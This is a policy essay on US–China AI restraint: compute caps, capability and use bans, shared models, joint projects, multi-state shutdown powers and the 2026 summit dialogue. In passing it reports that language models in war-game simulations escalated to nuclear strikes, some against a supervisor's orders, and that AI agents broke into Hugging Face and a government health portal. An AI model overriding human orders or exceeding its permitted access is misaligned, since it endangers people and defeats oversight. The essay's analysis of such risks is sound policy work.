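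Even a perfectly measured capability ceiling would leave power unequal. If the top American laboratories have 16 times the compute of the Chinese ones, as IFP estimates, they could run about 16 times as many copies of an equally capable and efficient model. Developers could also keep improving their training methods without using them to train a forbidden model. Stein-Perlman warns that this progress would accumulate, and that the slowdown would probably end suddenly once China stole the improved methods. He would rather limit compute or, failing that, delay deployment. Adding a compute cap would make a ceiling much safer, since the cap would also slow research.

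### Bans on particular abilities

Rivals may find it easier to agree to ban one ability than to cap AI capabilities in general. No government wants terrorists to have a model that can help them make a biological weapon, and a government that gives up that ability loses little trade or prestige.

But a developer can't always choose which abilities a better model will have. Pachocki says the recent advances in cybersecurity and mathematics emerged as models got better at prediction, and that it wasn't clear beforehand that they would appear at those prediction scores. The developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but someone with the model's weights can often undo that training.

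A ban on an AI capability works best when the capability depends on unusual data or equipment. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that AI chips in ordinary data centres could block training on certain risky biological data, confining it to controlled facilities. Machines that make DNA could likewise block dangerous sequences. A ban on hacking skills would be much harder to enforce this way, because a model can learn them from the same code that teaches it to program well.

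### Bans on particular uses

Under a use ban, a state may own a capable model but may not use it for certain purposes, such as deciding whether to launch nuclear weapons. Two leaders can declare such a ban in one sentence, without opening their laboratories to inspectors.

Some evidence supports such a ban. Fujimoto and Benz cite 2024 simulations by Rivera and colleagues in which five language models acted as military or foreign policy decision-makers. All five escalated conflicts, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions. In 2025 Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in 12 newer models, including nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders, and better reasoning did not prevent it. These models are out of date and a simulation carries no real consequences, but the results are a good reason not to leave a launch decision to a language model.

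Verifying a launch ban is much harder than declaring one. The Pentagon's plan for linking its forces, known as JADC2, uses AI to organise and analyse incoming information, and one of its aims is to include nuclear command and communications. A president with a few minutes to react might formally make the decision while relying almost entirely on information selected by an AI. To find out how much the AI influenced him, inspectors would need to examine some of a state's most secret systems.

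The same problem affects other weapons. States might want to prove that their drones need human approval before attacking. Special chips could help them prove this, but a state could replace the chips when a war began. It is also difficult to make a chip that detects whether it is controlling a drone, let alone whether the drone is delivering packages or bombs.

States may keep a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons even without inspections, because an AI that starts a nuclear war by mistake endangers its owner too. The temptation to break the ban is greatest for a state that doubts its leaders would survive a first strike, as the Soviet "dead hand" system shows. Such bans are worth having, and governments can agree on them early, but they do little to stop a state from gaining a decisive advantage from AI in all other areas.

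### Guarantees about power and deterrence

A state that is falling behind might therefore ask for a promise about the lead itself. In their paper on international uses of FlexHEG, a system of sealed AI chips with built-in monitoring, Onni Aarne and James Petrie examine what could support a guarantee that the balance of power won't change much. They also consider a narrower guarantee of other states' sovereignty, above all of their nuclear deterrents.

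They list seven ways to support a balance-of-power guarantee, which states could combine.

| Method | Main attraction | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the inputs to training | Relatively easy to check | Better algorithms keep raising capability |
| Limit total data-centre compute | Needs only good tracking of the chip supply | The two sides can still use their compute unequally well |
| Limit capability scores | Acts most directly on the lead | Needs tests that developers can't cheat |
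| Share access to leading models | Trailing states also benefit | Automatic sharing needs a trusted third party |
| Give each side a veto | Trailing states can bargain for a slowdown | A rival could disable useful computing |
| Develop frontier AI jointly | Members have fewer secrets to protect from one another | Requires large political concessions |
| Limit the size of armed forces | Outsiders can count many weapons | Does little about cyberattacks |

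Aarne and Petrie also use a simple model to ask whether states would stay in such an agreement. Suppose a government values the present balance at 1, winning the race at 1.5, and losing or a catastrophe at 0. If being the first to break the agreement gives it a 75 per cent chance of winning, a breach is worth 1.125 (1.5 × 0.75) times the chance of avoiding a catastrophe. The government should therefore comply if it puts the risk of catastrophe above about 11 per cent. With their own payoffs, Aarne and Petrie find that a risk of about 10 per cent could be enough to make compliance the better choice.

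This result is less reassuring if the government is more ambitious. If winning is worth 3, the risk has to exceed 56 per cent for compliance to be the better choice. If winning is worth 1.5 but an early breach gives a 95 per cent chance of victory, the threshold is about 30 per cent. The model therefore supports an agreement mainly between states that don't greatly value dominance and can respond quickly to a breach.

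A sovereignty guarantee is harder to support with evidence. To check for known threats, inspectors could count missile interceptors, as the parties to the ABM Treaty did, and perhaps also the sonar arrays, satellites and drones that would supply data to a submarine-hunting AI. To rule out unforeseen threats, they would have to monitor a state's entire research system. Aarne and Petrie think this might one day be possible if AIs running on sealed chips did most of the research, but they expect such monitoring to be intrusive and very difficult.

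A trailing state with access to the leader's best model could gather some evidence for itself. It could ask the model to break into copies of its command networks or find its submarines, and then fix the weaknesses it discovered. The test would not be conclusive, because the leader might keep a better model in reserve, but a government would probably trust the results of its own test more than a rival's promise.

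A broader sovereignty guarantee would forbid all powerful non-nuclear offensive weapons, which would help countries that have no nuclear weapons. Aarne and Petrie imagine drones that can distinguish attack from defence and refuse to attack. They call this one of their most speculative ideas and admit that it is unclear whether striking an enemy's missile bases would count as defence.

### Building advanced AI together

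Joint development would go further than guarantees. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose that one international institution be the only body allowed to develop advanced AI. Members would ban such work elsewhere and share the benefits, but companies could still build narrow AI for particular tasks. Hausenloy and colleagues deliberately leave aside whether governments would agree.

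Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* gives a more detailed plan, modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that ran early communications satellites. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would need the project's approval for any training run above 10²⁷ operations, twice the estimated total for Grok 4. Half the project's compute would be in the United States and half in the other founding countries. Countries that did not join but followed the rules would get part of the profits, access to some models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty.

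The United States would have 52 per cent of the shares and votes, enough to decide most questions alone. Major decisions would need two thirds, and the other founders' 15 per cent would bring the founding group to 67 per cent, just above that threshold. China could join later, but even if it bought the entire 23 per cent on offer and won over every country with a claim on the remaining 10 per cent, it could not block a major decision. To the Chinese government, this would look more like an American victory with partners than an end to the race.

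Forethought acknowledges that the plan would let the United States entrench its dominance in AI, which is one reason Washington might accept it. It also acknowledges that most of the world's people would be underrepresented, but doubts that the United States would join with less influence. Equal votes would be fairer and might attract China, but the country that supplied most of the compute and researchers would then have to accept being outvoted on how to use them.

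### Does sharing remove the motive to race?

Sharing AI models can remove much of the fear of being left behind, at least if it continues throughout development. A promise to share only the finished superintelligence would face the commitment problem, since the state that built it would no longer need anyone's cooperation. If the parties share each new model as it appears, a state that stops receiving them can respond while it is still nearly equal to the others.

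Access would also have to be hard to take back. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting shared models on other states' sealed chips, where users could run them privately but could not copy the weights or remove the safeguards. The developer could not withdraw the models but might charge a market price for them. The leader could then profit from its work without using access to coerce other states.

But equal models would not make states equally powerful. A country with more chips could run more copies, and one with more factories could turn the same designs into more weapons. Governments might then race to hand over their economies and armies to AI instead of racing to invent it. Sharing models weakens the motive to develop a better one first, but if states fear being dominated, they also need limits on compute or weapons.

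Another objection is that the model could be stolen, because a joint project brings people from several governments close to it. Forethought proposes encrypting the weights and giving each founder a part, so that no founder could reconstruct the model alone. But the project would have to bring the parts together to run the model, so it would still need very secure data centres. One project should be easier to guard than many competing ones, though a successful thief could take everything at once.

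A single project would have less reason to neglect safety to beat a competitor, but its leaders could control the most powerful technology in the world. Forethought's safeguards include shutdown switches that every founder could use and a rule against making the AI loyal to any one country or person. Even so, the author counts concentrated power and poor decision-making among the main reasons to hesitate, and has become less sure of the whole idea since first writing about it.

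### A shared power to stop development

The original MAIM proposal, in *Superintelligence Strategy*, relies on states to sabotage one another's dangerous projects. A multi-state version would put most frontier compute at a few guarded sites controlled by an international body. The body would develop advanced AI there, let member states use it for approved purposes, and cut off members that broke the rules. States could also switch off the chips remotely if enough of them agreed, perhaps as few as 30 per cent. As a last resort, a single state could attack the sites, which would be far from cities to limit the harm.

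Multi-state MAIM would fix some faults of ordinary MAIM. Inspectors would already be inside the data centres, and a shutdown switch should be more dependable than hidden sabotage. No great power could protect a dangerous project with a veto. If there were 20 members with equal votes, any six could stop the project.

The same six could also threaten to switch off AI that hospitals and power grids depended on to win an unrelated dispute. Raising the threshold to ten members would make such blackmail harder, but it would also allow 11 members, instead of 15, to protect a dangerous project by refusing to act. Aarne and Petrie describe a milder system in which each bloc can withhold licences that the others' chips need. They expect states to use it mainly as leverage to persuade the leader to slow down or share its technology.

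A host country could also seize a site and disconnect the switches. If the host were China or the United States, the other members would again have to decide whether to bomb a nuclear power. The members could put the sites in countries without nuclear weapons, much as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed spreading atomic plants around the world, but both leading powers would find it hard to move their most valuable computers abroad.

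*Against racing to AGI* objects to MAIM on the grounds that disabling large clusters would not stop progress in algorithms and hardware. This objection also applies to the multi-state version. The international body could take control of smaller and smaller computers, but it would eventually face the same problem as a falling compute cap. The multi-state version would also require the United States and China to give up far more control at the start than a compute cap or a capability ceiling would, so it is a poor choice for a first agreement between them.

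## Whether the United States and China want mutual restraint

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. Their governments have agreed to discuss AI and to warn each other about accidents. They have not agreed to limit how capable AI systems may be, how large training runs may be or how fast either country may develop AI. Agreeing to talk requires little of either government, so their written agreements need to be weighed against what their leaders say in public and what the governments do about chips.

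### What they agreed in September

The May summit produced plans for a formal dialogue. According to South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026), both governments worried that terrorists and criminal gangs would misuse AI. They held a first session during trade talks in the United States on 20–23 September. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* identifies the dialogue's leaders as Vice Premier He Lifeng and the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who also run the trade negotiations. This connects the talks directly to both presidents, but it also makes it easy for either side to trade AI safety against tariffs.

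After the Washington summit, each government published its own list of results. The American wording below comes from the White House fact sheet, as quoted in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026), and the Chinese wording comes from *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026).

| Subject | American text | Chinese text |
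|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Warnings | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for "AI incidents" |

The White House also said the two sides had agreed to use Trump's term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". China's text doesn't use the new term, and a Chinese spokesperson quoted in Al Bayan's *واشنطن وبكين تتعاونان لمعالجة الحوادث المتعلقة بالذكاء الاصطناعي* said only that Beijing respected the American wording. The disagreement is harmless in itself, but governments that describe a one-line agreement differently would have much more trouble agreeing on what counts as a forbidden model.

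The incident channel is the most practical result. Hundreds of AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health portal. If an American agent broke into a Chinese hospital's systems, Beijing could mistake the accident for an attack, and a quick warning through the channel might prevent retaliation.

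However, Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had said which incidents would qualify. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that nobody had yet said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the American government's broadcaster, that each country would first need to make its AI companies report serious incidents, and that the two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other.

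A warning also has to be believable. A government that had ordered a cyberattack could use the same channel to call it an accident. To prove that an attack really was an accident, a government might have to hand over records of what the AI did, and these could reveal how a laboratory's systems work. Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information, a problem that also makes inspections difficult.

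### What happened in Shenzhen

Bessent set out his hopes for the dialogue in a speech in New York on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgment in command. He also wanted to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems, but warned against illusions about their differences. He presented the dialogue as a way to manage competition.

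Trump and Xi met on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he counted this among the trip's major achievements. According to VOA, no written statement from the talks contains this agreement. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi called for AI to remain under human control but doesn't mention military decisions.

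Bessent's descriptions of the rule differ in scope. In the same interview he said that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and that a human must be involved before any major operation. A drone that chose its own target in a small skirmish would break the broad version of the rule but perhaps not the version limited to major actions. "Involved" is also vague, since it covers an officer who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds.

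Past US and Chinese decisions give reasons both to trust and to doubt the Shenzhen understanding. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put that in writing. But at a February 2026 conference in Spain on military AI, both countries declined to sign a declaration on the responsible use of the technology, which about 35 other countries supported. The new understanding could be a change of policy since then, or it could be Bessent's generous summary of a conversation. Beijing has not publicly confirmed his version.

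It is unclear whether the dialogue's promised November exchange took place. The Korea Times had read the White House's wording as referring to the leaders' meeting. The leaders discussed AI there, so either government could count that meeting as the exchange. But neither Xinhua's account nor Bessent's interview describes a separate session at which officials compared tests or settled how the incident channel would work. By contrast, China's commerce ministry announced the first meeting of the new US-China Board of Trade, held by video on 13 November. On the public record, the November diplomacy produced an unwritten understanding but no working procedures.

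### What they say and do about the race

In his speech at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence. He called the technology almost completely good, with some bad elements that needed watching. Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ* reports that he also promised to prevent such regulation. His objection would cover a cap on training even if the agreement were between two governments and not "globalist", because the cap would control superintelligence.

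His account of what China wants has been inconsistent. Before the September summit, he wrote that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that China did too, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). He presumably meant that neither side wanted new rules. But around the time of the summit, he told reporters that the Chinese wanted to stop American progress because the United States was so far ahead.

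China's public statements don't support the second claim. In Xinhua's *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-U.S. relationship into action* (2026), Xi accepts that the two countries compete in AI but says they have more reason to cooperate. He wants them to combine their strengths instead of guarding against each other, and to prevent misuse. He doesn't offer to slow China's AI development or ask the United States to slow its own. China is behind and short of chips, so by "cooperation" Xi may mostly mean an end to export controls.

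Those controls are getting tighter. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department restricted the use of advanced chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies can rent. According to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, exporters now need licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States. China threatened countermeasures. It could restrict rare earths again, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* notes that its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire in late November.

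Export controls restrain only the rival, so they are weak evidence of whether Washington would accept limits on itself. Both a frightened government and one that wanted to dominate would impose them. Chinese companies can still buy Nvidia's H200 with a licence, and Trump has suggested selling them the more advanced Blackwell chips in two or three years, once something better exists. A government that believed superintelligence was close and would be decisive would be unlikely to plan to sell its rival those chips so soon.

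China's behaviour is just as hard to interpret. Bessent said that China had ordered few H200 chips because it was trying to build its own, though he thought it was probably many years behind. If Beijing were racing all out to reach superintelligence first, it would presumably buy every good chip it was allowed to. But it may be accepting a slower start so that Washington can't cut off its supply later. The low orders are therefore evidence that China isn't racing all out now, but much weaker evidence that it won't compete over the longer term.

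### Who would gain from stopping now?

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, believes cooperation is difficult because the American lead is small enough for China to believe it can catch up. He told a panel that the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship can support, although talks could still help both governments understand the risks.

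An example with invented numbers shows why it is a problem if the country that is behind still hopes to win. Suppose winning the race is worth 10 to either country, and losing it or suffering a disaster is worth 0. An agreement avoids the risk of disaster and divides the 10 between them. Each country accepts only if its share is worth at least as much as racing. If Washington sees a 20 per cent risk of disaster, and an 80 per cent chance of winning if disaster is avoided, racing is worth 0.8 × 0.8 × 10 = 6.4 to it.

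| Risk of disaster | America's estimate of its chance | China's estimate of its chance | America needs | China needs | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 20% | 6.4 | 1.6 | Yes |
| 20% | 80% | 40% | 6.4 | 3.2 | Yes, barely |
| 20% | 80% | 50% | 6.4 | 4.0 | No |
| 30% | 80% | 50% | 5.6 | 3.5 | Yes |

In the third row, the two countries' estimates of their chances add up to 130 per cent, so at least one of them is too optimistic. Together they demand more than there is to share, which is McGuire's difficulty. An equal split would fail in every row, even where a deal is possible, because the United States needs more than 5. Terms that preserved some of the American lead might work if China received something else in return, as Japan did for accepting a smaller fleet in 1922.

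The last row shows that greater fear of disaster can restore a deal without changing anyone's hopes of winning. This supports a more optimistic view than McGuire's. In a commentary on the May summit, Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai called the long-term prospects for US-Chinese cooperation on AI promising. McGuire and Fudan could both be right, since the fear of an accident might grow even if the rivalry did not ease. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, another American think tank, expected no breakthrough in November but thought a modest agreement could be a foundation for later ones.

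Each side also suspects the other of wanting talks because it is losing. Trump says China wants to stop the United States because it can't catch up. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and commentators said Washington had asked for the September talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. As long as both governments see an offer of restraint as a sign of weakness, neither has much reason to make the first one. A third country could help by making the first offer.

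### What other countries and the United Nations can add

In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess the evidence on AI's risks and benefits, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is due to meet in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Both deal only with non-military AI, and neither can inspect a laboratory or order anyone to stop developing AI. In September 2025 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI.

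The panel could still affect what the two leading powers want. If an American official tells Beijing that superintelligence is dangerous, the warning may sound like an attempt to keep China behind, and Washington has the same reason to distrust a Chinese warning. A panel drawn from many countries is easier to believe. In the example above, persuading both governments that the risk of disaster was 30 per cent instead of 20 would be enough to make a deal possible. But the panel's experts would need to know about the strongest models, which companies often keep secret for months.

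Middle powers have brought the United States and China together to discuss AI, but they haven't kept the two in agreement. In 2023 Britain invited both to a summit at Bletchley Park, where they signed a declaration saying that the most capable AI could cause catastrophic harm. At the follow-up summit in Paris in 2025, China signed the final statement but the United States did not.

Some middle powers can offer more than invitations. The Netherlands and Taiwan control essential steps in making chips, and countries such as Malaysia and Singapore host data centres that Chinese customers use. They could share records of who is renting computing power, or provide sites where American and Chinese engineers test verification equipment. They are much less likely to withhold supplies to force Washington into an agreement, because several of them rely on the United States for protection. China is also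 building its own following. Asia Times says China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly poorer ones, in July 2026. If two rival blocs form, each could become harder for the other to inspect.

### Pressure inside the United States

Some of the strongest American calls for restraint come from people who build AI. They include the employees who signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, and OpenAI's chief scientist, who proposed common limits on training. Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote the sabotage doctrine MAIM and is now Meta's chief AI officer, published the essay "Superintelligence is Arriving" on 22 November. He found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people in every field, and urged researchers to leave the "default path".

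VOA reports that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, shared Wang's essay and went much further. She wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and said this couldn't wait until 2027. One representative's post doesn't show majority support in Congress. The public may be more willing than Congress to accept slower progress. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 per cent of Americans wanted to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly. They might have answered differently if the question had mentioned falling behind China.

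Trump's party lost ground in the November midterm elections, and the new Congress meets in January 2027. It can hold hearings, fund research on verification and require companies to report incidents, but it can't easily force the president to negotiate, because overriding his veto takes two thirds of both chambers. A formal treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate. The president could make a less formal agreement on his own authority, but his successor could drop it just as easily, so Beijing has good reason to want a more binding commitment.

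Qian's interviews suggest that no lead would ever be large enough for American officials to feel safe slowing down. If that is right, pressure from voters and engineers won't change American policy unless it also changes how officials think about losing the race because of an accident.

### Should the United States limit itself first?

Supporters of domestic limits say they are useful whatever China does, because an American company that loses control of a system harms Americans first. In practice, an international agreement also requires domestic rules, because Washington can't warn Beijing about an accident that a company never reported or promise a limit that it has no legal power to impose. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic aim for the talks was to discuss how each country sees the risks and what it can do within its own system to reduce them.

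The opposing view is that restraint at home gives China the lead. Bessent calls the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers already use. Dodge and Hochberg's worry that only one side might comply also supports this view.

How much of its lead the United States would lose by slowing down depends on how much Chinese developers rely on copying American work. Suppose the lead is eight months and American laboratories work at half speed for a year. If Chinese developers continue at full speed, the lead falls to two months. If their progress slows by a quarter because there is less to copy, it falls only to five. The evidence on distillation points towards the second case, but it is too weak to justify risking the American lead.

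Some domestic limits would slow a laboratory by only days or weeks, such as reporting incidents, testing models before release and protecting model weights from theft. It makes sense to start with these, and better security would probably preserve the American lead. A large unilateral slowdown is harder to defend, but Congress could pass limits that take effect only when China adopts comparable ones and inspectors can check them. Such a law would show Beijing what it could gain by agreeing, and would do the United States little harm if Beijing refused.

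### Which preferences the evidence fits

The United States and China behave as if their incentives vary by subject. Neither wants an AI accident to start a war or a terrorist to get a biological weapon, and on those subjects each does better if both are careful. Their September agreement fits this well, but it doesn't support the stronger claim that they would rather both stop improving AI than continue to compete.

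On capability, Trump's statements come closest to deadlock, in which a state prefers an open race even to mutual restraint. He expects to win, rejects controls and treats a proposal to stop as a Chinese trick. Bessent's position fits either deadlock or a prisoner's dilemma, in which Washington would accept mutual restraint but would rather race while China holds back. China's preferences are less clear, because its calls for human control would fit equally well with a frightened state that wants both sides to slow down or a state that is trying to gain time.

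Statements can't settle whether the United States and China want mutual restraint, because either government can easily make them without meaning them. Suppose an American analyst thinks China is equally likely to want mutual restraint or to want to win. China would call for human control of AI 95 per cent of the time if it wanted restraint, and 80 per cent of the time if it wanted to win, because the call sounds good. Hearing it should raise the analyst's estimate that China wants restraint only from 50 to 54 per cent. Now suppose China would let foreign inspectors into a large data centre 40 per cent of the time if it wanted restraint, but only 4 per cent of the time if it wanted to win. Seeing it admit them should raise the estimate from 50 to 91 per cent.

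Neither government has yet done anything comparable. Their statements are even less informative because the wording is ambiguous. *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) compares the two governments' accounts of the May summit and finds that both used the phrase "strategic stability" but meant different things by it.

Whether China wants an agreement is therefore unproven, and the present American administration probably does not want one that limits capabilities. This could change quickly, because the deadlock depends on governments expecting to win and thinking disaster unlikely. A Chinese model that matched the best American one would weaken the first belief, and a serious accident would weaken the second. Until then, a small sacrifice by either government would reveal more about what it wants than another summit. It could, for example, open one data centre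 to the other's inspectors, or report an embarrassing incident through the new channel before the other side discovered it.
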